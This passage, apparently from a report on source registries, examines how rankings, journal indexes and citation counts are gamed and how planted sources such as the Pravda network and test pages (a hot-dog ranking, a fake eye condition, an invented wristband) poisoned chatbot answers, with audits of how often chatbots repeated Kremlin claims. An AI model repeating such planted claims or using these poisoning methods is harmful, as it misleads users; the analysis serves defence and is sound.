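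The consequences could be serious for users of an allowlist. Quad9, a service that blocks dangerous sites, exempted every domain on Majestic's list, including 2,162 that Google Safe Browsing flagged as harmful.

The researchers then built a hardened list, Tranco, which combines the four rankings over 30 days. They estimate that an attacker needs at least four times as much effort as before to reach the same rank. To get a domain into Tranco's top million by manipulating only one of the four lists, an attacker would need to get it to about rank 11,000 on that list for one day, or keep it at about rank 333,000 for 30 days. They also estimate that about 1,000 forged visits were enough to reach rank 10,000 on Alexa. Combining the rankings therefore makes it much harder to manipulate thousands of entries or reach a high rank, but a determined attacker could still have got a single site onto the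 bottom of the list.

### Hijacked journals

Scopus has an independent board that selects journals, so it is much closer to a curated registry. The operators of hijacked journals avoid this selection by copying the title and ISSN (the standard serial number) of a journal the board has already accepted. Of the 67 hijacked journals that Abalkina (2024) found in Scopus, 33 got unauthorised articles into the index, 23 compromised the link to the journal's homepage, and 11 did both.

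That is a tiny share of the more than 26,000 active journals in Scopus, according to a news report reposted by Library Learning Space, but a single hijacked journal can add a lot of text. The operators charge authors up to $1,000 a paper, so they earn more by publishing more. Retraction Watch's *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world’s leading databases* (2021) describes a clone of a Romanian cell biology journal. Scopus had indexed fewer than 100 of the journal's articles a year, then nearly 3,200 in the first months of 2021, including one about the Soviet Union's war against Germany.

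The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024) describes several ways hijackers pass off a cloned journal website as the genuine one. They may get an index to link to the clone, hack the genuine site or register its lapsed domain. They also choose journals that appear only in print and have no established website. If an index links to the clone, an author who uses it to check the journal could end up on the fake site.

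Elsevier removed 13 such links from Scopus and then, in December 2023, deleted the homepage links of every journal. This stopped hijackers from using the links but not from getting articles indexed, and Retraction Watch later published evidence that they were still doing so. Deleting the links also took away a quick way for honest authors to find a journal's real website.

Abalkina's Hijacked Journal Checker grew from just over 100 entries in May 2022 to more than 400 by December 2025, and she told Retraction Watch that 70 to 80 new hijacked journals appear each year. Fraudsters often abandon an address once somebody exposes it, and different networks have cloned one title, the *Seybold Journal*, five times. The checker, which Retraction Watch (2022) last updated in April 2026, shows each clone's address beside the genuine one. A developer could use it as a blocklist, but it would not block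 clones that have yet to be listed.

### Bought citations and invented authors

Google Scholar has no selection board and indexes almost any paper it finds online. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, used false papers to inflate researchers' citation counts. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented an author and the author's university, then had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news. The papers cited only one another and some papers that did not exist.

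Three sites that host research papers, Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate, accepted the fake papers. The researchers could not register the author on arXiv, which requires an email address from a credible institution or an endorsement from another scientist. Google Scholar soon credited the author with 380 citations and ranked him as the 36th most cited scientist on fake news. Authorea deleted the account and its papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations. Removing a fake source therefore does not undo its effect on scores unless those scores are also corrected.

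Ibrahim and colleagues then paid $300 for 50 more citations. The citations arrived within 40 days in five papers, four of them in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Citation counts are even easier to inflate than PageRank because every citation counts in full, however many a paper contains, whereas a web page's score is divided among its links. One three-page paper in the study cited the same author 167 times.

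A selective index such as Scopus helps, but it is not complete protection. The researchers compared five authors who had suspicious citation records with similar ordinary authors. In each author's peak year, Scopus showed on average 96% fewer citations than Google Scholar for the suspicious authors and 43% fewer for the others. But the seller said that 14 of the 22 journals it used were in Scopus.

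The researchers also propose the c²-index as a warning sign. It is the largest number n for which n papers each cite an author at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, while very few of 900 randomly chosen authors scored above 10. Some Nobel laureates also have high scores, so the researchers multiply the index by the share of an author's citations that come from those n papers. After this adjustment, no laureate scores above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all score above 5. A registry could use a similar measure to find sites that get most of their links from a few others.

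Many of these fakes come from paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers and sometimes citations too. *BuyTheBy* (2026) collected 18,710 of their advertisements. In one, the seller guarantees that Scopus will index the paper and offers six author places per title. Yagmur Ozturk and colleagues looked for offers of places in the conference proceedings of the engineering society IEEE. They expected about a hundred and found nearly 4,000, Ozturk said in an interview, *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (Berroir, 2026). Some sellers also trade on the reputation of others, such as one that uses the name of a major publisher, described in Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026).

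Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles that found paper mills had inflated the citation counts of thousands of them. The suspect papers had many citations but few readers. Comparing citations with readership is a good check because an attacker has to fake both convincingly.

### What happens when fakes arrive in bulk

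Good reviewers can still produce a bad registry if most applicants are fake. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of genuine applicants and catch 95% of fakes:

| Genuine applicants | Fake applicants | Genuine admitted | Fakes admitted | Fakes as share of new entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 500 | 85% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in every row. To keep fakes at 5% of new entries in the last row, they would have to catch 99.95% of the fakes. At half an hour per application, review time also rises from 100 hours to 5,050, well over two years of work for one full-time reviewer. Rushed reviewers would probably miss more fakes.

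A second, independent review would reduce the 500 fakes to 25 and the 90 genuine entries to 81, so fakes would still make up 24%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same forged documents may fool both reviewers. If each fake had a 5% chance of being listed, an attacker who needed only one listed site could submit 100 and would get at least one listed 99.4% of the time.

These figures are based on reviewers judging each application separately. If the fakes share an owner, a template or an editorial board, reviewers who catch one can find the others through it. Registries should therefore check each application against the criteria and also compare applications with one another.

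### AI on both sides

Language models make a flood like this much easier to produce. They can write a fake clinic's articles, staff biographies and privacy policy in minutes, and a careful attacker can vary the wording to hide any shared template. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that invented researchers with typical AI-generated names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, are already turning up in the academic record.

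Other fabricated papers carry the names of real academics. Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (2026) reported in November that a group of little-known journals was publishing them. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert about a new paper he had supposedly published. According to *恶劣骗局* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, the paper stayed online after Said complained, but under somebody else's name, and two days later under a third. He also found two similar-looking journals with the same editors. One had published dozens of papers under famous names, including those of Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell.

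AI can also review applications, which saves much of the work of reading 10,000 of them. But fewer fakes will get in only if the AI is more accurate than the reviewers it replaces. The best language model in the tests by Loru and colleagues caught 97% of unreliable news sites. At that rate, 300 of the 10,000 fakes would still get in. The applicant also writes the text that the model reads, and could hide instructions in it.

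AI reviewers would be most useful for checking facts outside the application. Abalkina exposed the law journal with invented editors partly by searching their universities' directories for three of them and finding none. She also advises checking when a journal's website was registered and whether the journal's papers fit its title. Current models can make such checks for every applicant, which few human teams could do.

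Forgers can adapt by buying an old domain or by listing real professors, as the journals that used Said's name did. The registry would then have to ask the professors whether they are involved, using contact details from their universities' websites. Their confirmation is harder to fake than prose because the attacker doesn't control their answers.

### Getting a genuine source removed

An attacker can also push a genuine source off a fixed-length list by boosting others above it, without filing a complaint. Le Pochat and colleagues considered companies that track web users and want to avoid researchers' notice. Researchers usually study the sites on a popularity list, so a tracking company could boost other sites until every site with its software dropped off. They calculated from published data that, in the easiest case, this would require boosting 24 domains for the top 1,000 and 7,032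 for the top million. They did not carry out the attack.

Scores can similarly be used against legitimate sources. Jia and colleagues left negative links between documents out of AuthRank because attackers could use them to push down legitimate documents. Somebody could also buy citations for a rival and then report the rival for fraud, since the seller needs only an author's name and papers. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a high c²-index does not prove misconduct.

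Hijacking also puts honest journals at risk, because a curator who finds unauthorised articles in a genuine journal's Scopus profile may remove the whole profile. Scopus removed seven journals in February 2026, and AcademicJobs' *Scopus February 2026 Journal Delistings* gives "outlier behavior" as one of the reasons. A sudden jump in output would look like an outlier even if hijackers caused it, as they did in the Romanian journal's case.

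There is a count of hijacked journals, but no comparable count of genuine sources removed through false complaints. The nearest evidence is about individual papers. An analysis of retractions from 1997 to early 2026, covered by Retraction Watch, found that Elsevier reinstated more retracted papers than the other publishers examined. This shows that publishers reverse some removals, but not that anyone complained in bad faith. Political pressure is better documented, as in the US government's dispute with NewsGuard, but that pressure was aimed at an organization that rates sources, not at a source on a list.

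An attacker can also file false complaints in bulk. If a registry wrongly upholds 2% of false complaints, an attacker who files 50 separate ones against a hospital has about a 64% chance of getting it removed. The registry could prevent this by treating repeat complaints as one unless they contain new evidence.

Investigating every complaint carefully protects honest sources but leaves fakes online for longer. Retraction Watch's *How did content from a hijacked journal end up* (2020) includes a reply about unauthorised articles in Scopus that came from a clone of the *Transylvanian Review*. According to the reply, such cases need "deep investigation" before anybody acts, and removing the articles took longer than it should have. A registry could act at once on evidence it can verify itself, such as a change in a domain's registration, and contact the source before acting on anything else.

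## What have planted sources done to deployed chatbots?

Planted sources have put false claims into the answers of most major chatbots, mainly on questions that few reliable sites discuss. Audits have found chatbots repeating Russian propaganda in 5% to about 70% of answers. The results differ largely because the auditors asked different kinds of questions and used different definitions of repeating a claim.

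### The Pravda network

The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

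Researchers disagree about the network's size, probably because its domains change and some researchers count subdomains separately. In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. In *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported more than 150 sites and more than 80 languages.

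Few people read these sites. One of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month, against an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". The purpose is inferred from the huge output and tiny readership, though John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose stories the network has spread, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

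The network copies almost all of its content. Its main sources in March 2026 were Russian news outlets such as TASS, RIA Novosti and RT, and it also copies posts from the messaging service Telegram. On 3 February 2026, twenty of its sites reported that Ukraine's president had told the Belgian prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They cited an article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place. A chatbot that searched for the story could have found twenty sites in several languages that all seemed to confirm it.

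### Links from Wikipedia and the press

Sites that registries would rate highly have also linked to the network. In March 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst found 1,907 links to it on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*). Russian-language and Ukrainian-language pages had 79% of the links, and English-language pages had 133. The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, part of the network's earliest version.

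DFRLab sees signs of a strategy in the pattern, but it doesn't identify who added the links. Ordinary editors could have added many of them while looking for local news. Some of the Ukrainian pages document Russian military losses, which the Kremlin is unlikely to want to publicise. The count also doesn't show how many of the links support a false statement. It matters mainly because it shows that a site with no readers of its own had become a cited source in an encyclopedia that most developers train on.

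ISD looked for links elsewhere and found them on 919 sites between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and sorted them by how they treated the network:

| Treatment of the linked article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, without mentioning the influence operation | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
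| Link only in a comment section or similar place | 5% |

More than three quarters of the pages came from sites that mainly publish commentary, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also treated an article from the network as credible. NewsGuard was one of the few to link to the network with a proper warning. Link formulas ignore what a page says about the sites it links to, so even a link with a warning could raise the network's score. Writers can avoid this by giving the address as plain text or marking the link so that search engines disregard it.

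### Two audits, 33% and 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false claims that the network had spread and concluded that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. The figure became widely known, but seven months later *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
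| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each with three kinds of prompt | 13 questions, each asked 32 times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found fairly similar rates of links to the network but differed much more on how often chatbots endorsed the claims. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this difference. NewsGuard tested each claim with three kinds of prompt: an "innocent" one asking for the facts, a "leading" one assuming that the claim was true, and a "malign" one meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. It did not publish separate results for the three. If chatbots had answered every innocent prompt correctly, they would have had to endorse the claim in half of their other answers for the overall rate to reach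 33%.

NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. both tested the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov et al. asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. NewsGuard's question assumes the ban happened, while the other leaves room for a no. Real users ask both kinds of question, so a leading prompt is a fair test. A malign prompt mostly tests whether a propagandist can use the chatbot as a writing tool.

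The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Another 20 answers cited the Pravda network but called the claim unverified or described "conflicting reports". Counting all 20 as misinformation would raise the total from 21 to 41, or about 10% of answers. There may have been other hedged answers that cited different sources, but scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

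Of the four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested, Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the network, xAI's Grok-2 gave the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Copilot linked to the network every time the researchers asked it three of the questions, including one about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. So although the average was only 8%, Copilot was consistently vulnerable on a few subjects. Repeating the questions 32 times showed how stable the answers were, but 13 questions are a small sample of what people might ask.

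Both groups tested chatbots that their makers have since replaced. NewsGuard has a commercial interest because it sells source ratings to AI developers. It also didn't say which chatbot gave which answers. Alyukov and colleagues, who are academics, declared no competing interests and published their prompts and data. They ran their test about six weeks after NewsGuard's report, so companies could have blocked some of the sites in the meantime.

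### Topics with little reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. None of the 96 answers to their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to the network. All 34 links came in answers to five narrow questions about subjects that few journalists had written about, where a search engine has little else to return. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were short of good sources and that the network had not successfully groomed them.

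Their evidence is good on where the problem occurs but weaker on whether the network is to blame. They argue that an operation designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. An attacker can also create a void by inventing an event, because reliable outlets seldom report that something has not happened. Russian operators have invented newspapers to carry such stories. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, chatbots failed to recognise the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as propaganda fronts, according to Lawfare.

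The equivalent for a registry of medical sites would be a supplement that hospitals have never discussed. If a search returned only the seller's pages, giving them a low reliability score would help only if the system could also decline to answer.

### Training or live search?

Neither audit can show whether a false answer came from training or from a page the chatbot had just retrieved. The researchers could have separated the two by asking every question once with search on and once with it off. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user.

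In some cases, the dates suggest that a chatbot found a planted article through search rather than in its training data. One chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump and cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. No company could have trained a model on that article and released the model in two weeks, so the chatbot must have found the article online.

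Other answers are harder to explain. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues but never linked to the network. Only four of the 21 cited a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from training, other sites that repeated the same story, or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing less likely because different chatbots made the same mistakes and none of them invented web addresses.

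The network's articles have reached Common Crawl, an archive that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full list of its addresses, which makes its pages easy to find. Common Crawl saved mostly empty pages from Chinese websites in another influence operation, Glassbridge, because those sites load their articles with JavaScript.

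DFRLab then tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorised. Given the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce articles from a different Russian site, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Either Meta's filters removed those articles from the training data or the model did not memorise them.

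The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test provides no evidence about the network itself. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the 40,000 pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, but those planted a backdoor, not a false belief about a war. A model that memorises an article also won't necessarily present it as true.

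State media in training data can still influence models over the long term. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in Nature, focused on China, of how state control of the media affects what models say. Some developers already take precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data.

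### What later audits found

The largest audit so far supports the lower estimates for ordinary questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a system that generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news reports about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

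No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin claims, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. A company could therefore make its chatbot look good by choosing the measure that favors it. Greene and Shapiro also have a stake in the subject, because they want businesses to fund auditing tools like theirs, but their reassuring result does little to make the problem seem more urgent.

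The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately looked for data voids and got a far higher figure. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press barely covers. GDI assessed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

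However, GDI counts a claim as repeated even if the model attributes it to Russia and warns that nobody has confirmed it. Claude did something like this when asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. It gave the Russian defence ministry's claim, but said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. That is arguably a good answer, whereas Mistral simply said yes. Overall, when Mistral repeated a claim, it presented it as true 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

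Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked it about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating the takeover as settled fact. A single test can therefore overstate or understate how often a chatbot repeats a claim.

GDI also tried a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 in one and 13 in the other). The test was too small to rule out a benefit, but it suggests that a chatbot can still agree with a false claim when the claim's best-known publishers are blocked, perhaps because other sites have copied it. GDI compiles exclusion lists, so it had a reason to hope for a better result.

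In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine examined a fabricated organisation called the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The team took 50 claims from its articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in English, French and German.

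The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of 3,000 answers. They discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions or the nature of the source in another 30.9%, and rejected or debunked the claims in about 52%. The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links, according to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026). One organisation had made itself look like many sources, much as in a Sybil attack.

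At least some of the five models were small or old, though Miller calls them "frontier". Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* names GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the five. OpenAI replied that it had retired its model and had offered it only to developers. Mistral said that the raw model lacks the reasoning and context checks of its finished product. Google and xAI had not replied by publication. These are reasonable objections to using 16.6% as an estimate for current chatbots, but developers build products on cheap models too, and their users may never learn which model is answering.

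Two other findings from 2026 are less relevant to planted sources than their headlines suggest. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for the latest news from sanctioned Russian outlets, and three gave full summaries (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). This raises a question about enforcing sanctions, but nobody had deceived the chatbots, because the users had asked for those outlets. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, found state-aligned sources in 57% of answers about international conflicts. Its count includes citations of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, which are poor evidence that a chatbot has repeated propaganda.

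### Claims planted as a test

Journalists and researchers have shown how easily a planted page can shape a chatbot's answer when few other sources cover the subject. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. The subject was an almost perfect data void, since no other page ranked technology reporters this way. Google later said it had changed nothing in response. It and other companies appeared to be working harder on the problem, but people were still using the same technique.

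Fake research can fill a gap in the same way. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake papers about it online in 2024. The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake, but several chatbots later described the condition as real. A system that trusts a document because it looks like a scientific paper would have made the same mistake.

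In a demonstration in China, a marketing insider working with an undercover reporter invented a health wristband, the Apollo-9, and published an article about it. Two hours later, a major Chinese AI model recommended the wristband and cited the article. Over three days, the insider brought the total to 11 articles, including eight supposed expert reviews and two industry rankings. Two major AI platforms then featured the Apollo-9 prominently when asked to recommend health wristbands in general. This is a stronger result than the hot-dog test because the fake articles had to compete with many genuine reviews of real wristbands.

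The insider used a commercial tool called Liqing. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, Chinese shopping sites openly sell Liqing and similar tools at about $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider claimed more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, but the wristband test makes the claim more believable.

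These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. People publicise the attempts that succeed, and nobody knows how many invented rankings chatbots have ignored.

### Unsafe shops and a rejected source's way back

In November 2026, Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, reported risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's shopping answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi gains customers if brands worry about fake shops, and its figures depend on which sites it considers risky. An answer with one risky link among several good ones is also less dangerous than one that recommends only the risky site. The differences between the chatbots are perhaps more informative than the absolute figures, since the same tester examined all three.

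A source that one registry rejects can also reach a chatbot through another reference work. xAI's Grok model wrote most of the articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia the company launched in October 2025. Researchers at Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia's citations with Wikipedia editors' list of perennial sources. They found that sites the editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted appear far more often in Grokipedia's citations than in Wikipedia's. These sites include the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

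Other companies' chatbots have used Grokipedia in turn. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects such as the finances of Iranian organisations. It did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked about well-known false claims. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters. A blocklist that included Infowars would not have stopped a claim that Grokipedia had taken from Infowars, because the claim would have reached the chatbot under Grokipedia's address.

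## Can making entry costly keep fabricated sources out?

A deposit can make fabricated sources unprofitable, but only if the registry catches a good share of them. If it catches few, the deposit has to be so large that it also keeps out honest small sites. In the earlier flooding example, applying was free, so an attacker could send in 10,000 fakes and hope that some got through. If the registry charged for each application, the attacker would have to pay for every fake.

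### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a fake clinic's website costs c to build and earns its owner B if it survives on the list. The owner pays a deposit D with the application. With probability q the registry catches the fake and keeps the deposit, and otherwise the owner gets it back. The average profit is

(1 − q) × B − c − q × D

The fake therefore loses money on average when

D > ((1 − q) × B − c) / q

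If B is $1,000 and c is $50, a registry that catches 80% of fakes must require a deposit of more than (200 − 50) / 0.8 = $187.50. If it catches only 20%, the deposit must exceed (800 − 50) / 0.2 = $3,750, which is 20 times as much.

Honest applicants pay for the registry's mistakes. If staff wrongly reject 5% of genuine sites and keep their deposits, a genuine site loses about $9 on average with the smaller deposit and about $188 with the larger one. With the larger deposit, one clinic in 20 loses the full $3,750, and the others go without that money until the registry returns it.

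The same numbers give the average price of getting one fake onto the list. An attacker spends c + q × D on each attempt, and a share 1 − q of the attempts succeed:

price of a surviving fake = (c + q × D) / (1 − q)

With 80% detection and a $187.50 deposit, getting a fake source into the registry costs $1,000, exactly what the fake is worth. Doubling the deposit raises the cost to $1,750, while raising detection to 99% at the original deposit raises it to about $23,600. A registry with money to spend should therefore usually spend it on detecting fakes.

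AI lowers c, the cost of building a fake, but this barely changes the deposit needed to deter valuable fakes. At 20% detection, cutting c from $50 to $5 raises that deposit only from $3,750 to $3,975. If detection falls to 10%, the deposit must rise to $8,500 even with c still at $50. AI may well be reducing detection too. Data & Society describes moderators at arXiv, the server for research papers, who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. They now face fluent papers that can be meaningless, and they often cannot tell which ones are without reading more carefully.

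The cost of building a fake source matters more when the fake is worth little. A site that could earn $20 isn't worth building for $50, but it is for $5, unless something else deters the owner. The economist Gans similarly argues that high communication costs kept out more disinformation than information, so disinformation gains more when those costs fall.

All these calculations assume that the attacker cares about average profit and that the registry holds the deposit long enough to catch the fake source. If the registry returns the deposit after a year, a patient owner can publish accurate pages until then and start lying afterwards.

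### Other ways to charge for entry

A registry can also ask for time, proof of identity, a recommendation or computing work:

| Cost | What an honest applicant gives up | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The money, even if accepted | Pay it, if the fake is worth more |
| Refundable deposit | Use of the money, and all of it after a wrongful rejection | Stay undetected until the refund |
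| Waiting time | Months without a listing or with a low score | Start many sites early, or buy an old one |
| Identity check | Privacy, and time for paperwork | Use shell companies or hired names |
| Endorsement | Nothing, if it knows a listed source | Buy or take over an endorser |
| Computation | Machine time and electricity | Use other people's computers |

A fee can be smaller than a deposit because the attacker loses it every time. In the example, a fee of just over $150 is enough at 80% detection, and just over $750 is enough at 20%. However, every honest site also pays the whole fee, whereas its average loss with a deposit was $9 or $188. A fee is simpler to run because nobody has to decide who deserves to lose it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) saw this as an advantage on the internet, where people often distrust any central authority that could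 confiscate a deposit.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when people can drop a bad reputation by choosing a new name. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. All players can see what anyone has done under their current name. In each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

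If players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to maintain because the others can punish a cheat in the next round. But if they can take a new name freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly for a while, so that a good record is worth keeping. Under this arrangement, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", the newcomer cooperates while the established player is allowed to cheat.

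This works, but honest newcomers suffer for something they haven't done. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average score per round is

1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of players leave each round, the average payoff is 0.95, compared with 1 if everybody always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better when names are free and players occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free.

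A registry can give a new site a low score and raise it as the site builds up a clean record. In the supplement example, a new clinic with a score of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.9 would get 0.36 and rank below the hospital. An attacker would have to run the clinic honestly for years before it could compete. But in the model, players can't sell their names, whereas anyone can buy a lapsed domain whose former owner already built up a clean record.

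Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which would make the hostility to newcomers unnecessary if all players valued money equally. They then supposed that a dollar matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. Cheating once gains a player 1 point, so a fee that deters the rich must be worth about 100 points to a poor player. If players stay for ten rounds on average, a poor player can expect only about 10 points from cooperating, and won't join. In many cases, even the best possible fee excludes some poor players and still fails to deter the richest.

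Their preferred solution is to give each person one pseudonym per community that can't be replaced. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies the pseudonym with a blind signature, which means signing it without seeing it. The intermediary therefore knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one. Everybody then distrusts people without a certified pseudonym, and full cooperation is stable again. Poor players can take part because the pseudonym is free.

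Limiting each person to one entry suits a registry of people, such as reviewers, better than a registry of websites, because one person normally has one legal identity but can own 50 companies. A registry of websites could approximate this limit by requiring a named person to take responsibility for each site and capping the number of sites per person. It would still need a trusted authority, which Douceur showed is the only general defence against Sybil attacks.

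### Why computing puzzles did not stop spam

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a sender's computer solve a puzzle before sending an email. The puzzle would take a while to solve but only a moment to check. This approach is called proof-of-work. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the computer tries one number after another until the hash of the message details begins with enough zeros. Somebody who sends a few messages hardly notices the delay, but a spammer who sends millions should run out of computing time.

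Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and then worked out the limit in two ways:

1. If spammers buy their own computers, the puzzle has to make spam unprofitable. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and that price could return. At that price, the limit has to be 2,000 emails per machine per day, or one every 43 seconds.
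2. If spammers control a million hijacked computers, the puzzle has to cut total spam to 1% of legitimate email. The limit is then 250 emails per machine per day, or one every 346 seconds.

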